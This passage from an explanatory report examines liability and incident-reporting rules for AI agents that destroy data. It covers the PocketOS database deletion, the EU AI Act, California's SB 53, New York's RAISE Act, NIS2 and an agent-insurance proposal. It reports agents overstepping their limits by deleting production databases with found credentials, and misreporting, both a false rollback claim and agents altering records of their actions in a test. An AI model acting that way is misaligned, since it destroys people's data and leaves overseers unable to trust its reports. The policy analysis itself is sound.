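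For the diseases the agency later compared, the temporary forms recorded 3,913 cases, and the restored system eventually contained 4,098 for the same period. Part of the difference probably came from laboratory results that arrived later. The forms were therefore good enough for tracking outbreaks, but health centres still had to enter the official reports into the restored system.

This worked because the agency had a hotline that didn't depend on the burnt data centre, staff who could check reports by telephone, and a short list of essential information. It also still had electricity, telephones and the internet. A plan for a power or telephone outage would need paper forms, printed contact lists and perhaps messengers.

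Running machinery manually requires local controls that work without the central computers and enough trained people close enough to use them. Colonial Pipeline ran some of its lines by hand during the 2021 shutdown, but restoring the whole system took days. Regular periods of manual work help operators keep skills they can lose when AI handles routine control.

Restoring the system doesn't end the disruption, because work has built up in the meantime. UniSuper was still processing old requests after members could log in, so the balances they saw could be wrong. If an outage lasts D days, staff handle a share m of the normal work by hand, and the restored system can process a share e more than the normal daily amount, then:

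days to catch up = D × (1 − m) / e

If staff do 30% of the work by hand during a seven-day outage, a system with 20% spare capacity then needs another 24.5 days to clear the backlog. Raising the manual share to 60% cuts this to 14 days and may be cheaper than buying a faster system that would sit partly idle for the rest of the year.

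## What do laws and contracts require, and who is answerable?

A company that loses a database to an AI agent will probably bear most of the cost itself. The new AI safety laws rarely require anyone to report such a loss, because they mainly concern deaths, damage above a billion dollars and lasting failures of critical infrastructure. Older rules on cybersecurity and personal data cover more of these cases, because they apply whether or not AI was involved.

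### The dispute over PocketOS

Four companies were involved in the PocketOS deletion. Anthropic made the model, Anysphere made Cursor, Railway hosted the database, and PocketOS used the agent. The AI Incident Database lists Anthropic and Anysphere as developers and PocketOS as the deployer, but those labels don't determine who should pay for the damage.

Crane, who had paid for Anthropic's flagship model and written safety rules for the project, blamed Cursor and Railway. Cursor's documentation advertised "Destructive Guardrails" that could stop commands from damaging production systems. A customer who relies on an advertised safeguard has a reasonable complaint when it fails. Neither Anthropic nor Cursor had made a public statement when The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* appeared, so their side is missing.

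Crane blamed Railway more than Cursor, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The day before the deletion, Railway had promoted a new connection for AI agents, while its old API still erased volumes immediately. Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway's chief executive blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a full-permission token. That phrase makes the agent the customer's responsibility, but he also conceded that the old endpoint lacked Railway's usual delay. US courts generally don't accept a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, so the delay Railway added afterwards wouldn't decide a lawsuit.

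Many users on X replied that PocketOS could be just as much to blame. It had left a powerful token where the agent could find it, and its newest backup outside Railway's volume was three months old.

Crane left the question of the model's own responsibility for a later article. Anthropic could argue that it sells a general-purpose model and that others decide what the model can access. A claimant could answer that Opus 4.6 failed 8.2% of the cases in Anthropic's own test of destructive actions, so Anthropic could foresee this kind of damage.

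Railway's share of the blame looks the largest, because it could have protected every customer with the deletion delay it already offered on its web page. PocketOS could have protected only itself, though a daily copy stored elsewhere would have been enough. A court may never have to decide how to divide the blame, because the recovery removed most of the loss Crane could have claimed for. He contacted lawyers during the outage but later praised Railway's chief executive for restoring the data quickly.

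### What a customer can recover

An agent can't be sued, because no country treats it as a legal person. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* says there is no serious dispute that an agent's actions count as its owner's, but Stan (2026) concludes in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that the law has no clear answer. Both can be right, since it may be clear that some company is responsible but unclear which one, or how several companies should share the cost.

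One US case suggests that a software supplier and its customer can both be liable. In July 2024 a California court let a discrimination claim over Workday's hiring software proceed, on the theory that the software acted as the employer's agent. The court did not decide whether Workday was liable, and the case concerned employment law, so it is a weak guide to liability for a deleted database.

Contracts often limit a customer's claim before a court considers fault. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, note that under the business terms OpenAI and Anthropic issued in mid-2025, neither company owes a customer more than a year's fees, with some exceptions. A company that pays $500 a month and loses $200,000 of work could recover at most $6,000, or 3% of its loss, unless an exception applied. A company that uses a model through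 another firm's product, as PocketOS did, may have no contract with the model's developer. After the Replit deletion, the chief executive promised the user a refund as a gesture of goodwill.

A 2024 EU directive on product liability will soon give private individuals a stronger claim. It treats software as a product and lets people claim for destroyed or corrupted data without proving negligence. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It excludes data used for professional purposes, so a person could claim for lost family photographs but a car rental firm could not claim for lost bookings.

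### Safety components under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. In critical infrastructure, these are AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. An agent is therefore not high-risk just because a power company uses it.

The EU narrowed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the new text, under which a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. A component also qualifies as a safety component if its failure would endanger them. The introduction to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds that the provider, the company that supplies the system,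 determines its intended purpose. Systems used solely for purposes such as convenience, automation or better performance don't qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

An AI system that shuts down a pump when the pressure gets too high is clearly a safety component. An agent that maintains a utility's servers probably isn't, because its provider sells it for general office automation. But if that agent disabled the control-room alarms, a regulator might argue that it qualified because its failure could endanger people. The original Act gives water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm control in cloud computing centres as examples of safety components. An agent that repairs cloud software, as Kiro did at Amazon, is very different from both.

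### When a disruption becomes a "serious incident"

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a "serious incident". The legal definition, which the European Commission (2025) repeats in its draft guidance, covers incidents that lead to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, an indirect link between the AI system and the harm is enough.

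The word "irreversible" excludes many serious outages. A regional blackout that ends after 16 hours is reversible in the ordinary sense, although it may still count if somebody dies or equipment burns out. A utility that permanently loses the records it needs to operate could more plausibly call the disruption irreversible. Lost data might also be harm to property, but the definition doesn't settle whether data is property. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) had already asked how authorities could apply the threshold uniformly.

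Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report a serious incident as soon as they establish that their system caused it, or probably did, and no later than 15 days after learning of it (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*). The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible infrastructure disruption and ten days for a death (activeMind.legal, *Article 73*). Two days is too short to reconstruct what an agent did across several systems, so the Act lets providers send an incomplete report and add to it later.

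These duties have little practical effect yet. The July amendments postponed the high-risk rules for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Rules for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The European Union attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and a heavier compliance burden than expected.

The reporting article has applied since August 2026, as the amendments didn't postpone it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify infrastructure systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Providers of infrastructure systems therefore probably have nothing to report under it before then. Systems already on the market by that date will generally stay outside the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly, though public authorities' systems must comply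 by August 2030.

The amendments also require a company to report to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority if it makes both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it. Reports about safety components in critical infrastructure still go to national authorities, which may know the local grid or water company better.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The EU's voluntary code of practice explains how to meet it. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers who sign the code have two days to report a serious and irreversible infrastructure disruption that their model led to, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. They must keep the reports for at least five years, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the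 Code of Practice*. If an agent permanently damaged a power grid tomorrow, this reporting duty would be the most relevant part of the AI Act, provided the model's developer found out.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers whose annual revenue, including affiliates', exceeds $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

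SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading the control of its developer or user.

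Frontier developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law lists four kinds of incident:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury
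- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. Like that law, the act applies to large frontier developers and uses a $1 billion threshold for property damage, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred.

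Suppose an agent deletes the customer database of a 400-person company, and repairs and lost sales cost it $3 million. That could threaten the company's survival, but at least 334 companies would have to lose that much in one incident for the total to exceed the $1 billion threshold. The lost sales might not count, since they aren't clearly damage to property. If nobody was hurt and the model hadn't deceived its developer, neither state would require a report.

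The Replit agent's false statement about the rollback wouldn't qualify either, because the agent misled a user, not the developer of its model. The Hugging Face attack comes closer to qualifying, because OpenAI's agents altered records of their actions during a test that OpenAI hadn't designed to provoke deception. It would meet California's definition only if it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

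### Duties of infrastructure operators

A power company or hospital may have to report an outage even when the developer of the AI model does not. The main rules are:

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU's NIS2 directive | Mostly medium and large organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, health and cloud computing | Incidents that cause or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month later | National laws were due in October 2024, but many countries were late |
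| US law on critical-infrastructure incidents (CIRCIA, 2022) | Operators that CISA's rule will define | Substantial cyber incidents | 72 hours | Depends on a final CISA rule; CISA missed the October 2025 deadline and set a new target of May 2026 |
| US banking regulators' rule | Banks | Incidents that seriously disrupt their services | 36 hours | Applied since 2022 |
| US pipeline security directive | Operators of designated critical pipelines | Cybersecurity incidents | 24 hours | First issued in 2021, after the Colonial attack |

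NIS2 fits accidents caused by agents better than the AI Act does. It covers events that compromise the availability or integrity of data and services, even if there was no attacker and the damage is temporary. It also requires organisations to manage access and maintain backups, and makes senior managers responsible for approving and overseeing these measures. If an agent made a hospital's patient records unavailable for a day, the hospital would probably have to report it.

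The Commission's draft guidance is meant to avoid duplicate reports of the same event. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains that in sectors with their own reporting rules, such as those under NIS2, providers would report only violations of fundamental rights under the AI Act. This saves work, but a cybersecurity authority would receive most of the infrastructure reports, and it might not ask which model or agent was involved.

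The US law is less clear about agents because CIRCIA defines a cyber incident as one that endangers information or systems "without lawful authority". An agent that uses a stolen password clearly lacks authority, but an agent that deletes the wrong database using a valid credential from its owner is harder to classify. The banking rule is broader. Regulators gave a failed system upgrade that causes widespread outages as an example of a reportable incident.

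A smaller European company may have to report a lost database under the General Data Protection Regulation, which counts accidental destruction of personal data as a breach even if nobody else sees the data. The company has 72 hours to notify the regulator, unless the loss is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Most US state breach laws apply only when somebody obtains personal data without permission, so deletion alone wouldn't trigger them.

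### The Singapore Consensus

The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) spreads responsibility for agents across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects. Its more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included staff of AI companies and government institutes. They argue that no single group can make agents reliable and secure, and they set out ten principles, including least privilege, traceable identity, interruptibility and human oversight.

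In the PocketOS case, this would mean Anthropic should train the model not to overreach, Cursor should enforce its limits, Railway should offer narrow tokens and delayed deletion, and PocketOS should keep a separate backup. This division is sensible and matches what each company could control, but it is voluntary and doesn't settle who pays when several of them fall short. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

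### Insurance that pays when an agent breaks a rule

Hua and colleagues propose a financial incentive in which a company that provides an agent would deposit money to back a promise, for example that the agent won't delete anything without permission. The promise would be stored on a public blockchain, a shared record that the company can't alter afterwards. Software in the harness would log the agent's tool calls and regularly publish a hash of the log (a short code that stops matching the log if anyone changes it).

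A user who believes the agent broke the promise would file a claim and post a bond. The provider would then have three days to send the full log to an independent checker. If the log showed a violation, or the provider failed to produce a matching log, the user would receive a fixed payment and get the bond back. Otherwise the provider would keep the bond. The user wouldn't have to rely on the provider's goodwill, or on a log that the provider or its agent could secretly edit.

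In tests on three collections of agent tasks, the checker found a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, and in 79.8% when the agents recorded permissions and important actions in a more structured form. It wrongly found violations at a rate of 6.7% with the original records and 7.4% with the structured ones.

The bond has to be large enough to discourage false claims. Suppose a user files a claim after a run in which the agent did nothing wrong, and the checker wrongly accepts 7.4% of such claims. With payment p and bond b, filing is profitable on average if:

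0.074 × p > 0.926 × b

The bond must therefore be at least 8% of the payment. For a payment of $10,000, that is about $800, which could deter honest users too.

A fixed payment may also be far smaller than the loss. In one of Hua and colleagues' examples, the deposit is ten times a single payment, so it could cover only ten claims at once. A fault like the one behind the July 2026 home-directory deletions could affect many users in the same week, and later claimants would have to wait for the provider to add money. The scheme also works only for rules that a program can check. The PocketOS agent sent its deletion as an ordinary web request from a command line, so the checker would have to recognise that request as a deletion.

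### Should companies have to report more incidents?

The strongest reason for wider reporting is that nobody outside the AI companies can calculate how often agents destroy data. The OECD monitor classified the PocketOS case as an AI incident because it harmed the company and its customers, but the monitor relies on what becomes public. Mandatory reports from ordinary companies would also include losses whose victims have no large audience on social media. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks and quick action among the aims of its reporting duty, and neither works well if reports begin only after irreversible damage to infrastructure.

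Aviation offers a useful precedent for reporting failures by AI agents. Since 1976, US pilots and controllers have been able to report near misses confidentially to a system run by NASA, with some protection from penalties, so investigators can learn from mistakes that injured nobody. If several companies lost data through the same fault in an agent, a similar system could help investigators identify the fault before it affected a hospital.

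Cost is a serious objection to mandatory reporting, particularly for small companies without a legal department. A low reporting threshold could also overwhelm regulators with minor cases. If companies had to report every flag of the kind GPT-6 Astra received in OpenAI's simulation, a thousand companies that each gave agents 10,000 tasks a day would send about 2.3 million reports a year, few of them involving a lasting loss.

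Reports can also create legal risk. A company that admits its agent deleted customers' records gives those customers evidence for a lawsuit, so it may prefer not to investigate too closely. Publishing details before others have fixed the same weakness could help attackers. The company that suffers the loss may not know which model caused it, and the model's developer may never hear about the loss.

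A narrower reporting duty would answer most of these objections. Companies could be required to report only when an agent permanently destroyed other people's data or stopped a service that others rely on for more than, say, four hours. The reports could be confidential and inadmissible as evidence of fault, and small companies could use a one-page form. Developers would separately publish how many tasks their agents had completed, since a count of losses can't show whether agents are becoming safer if their use is also growing.
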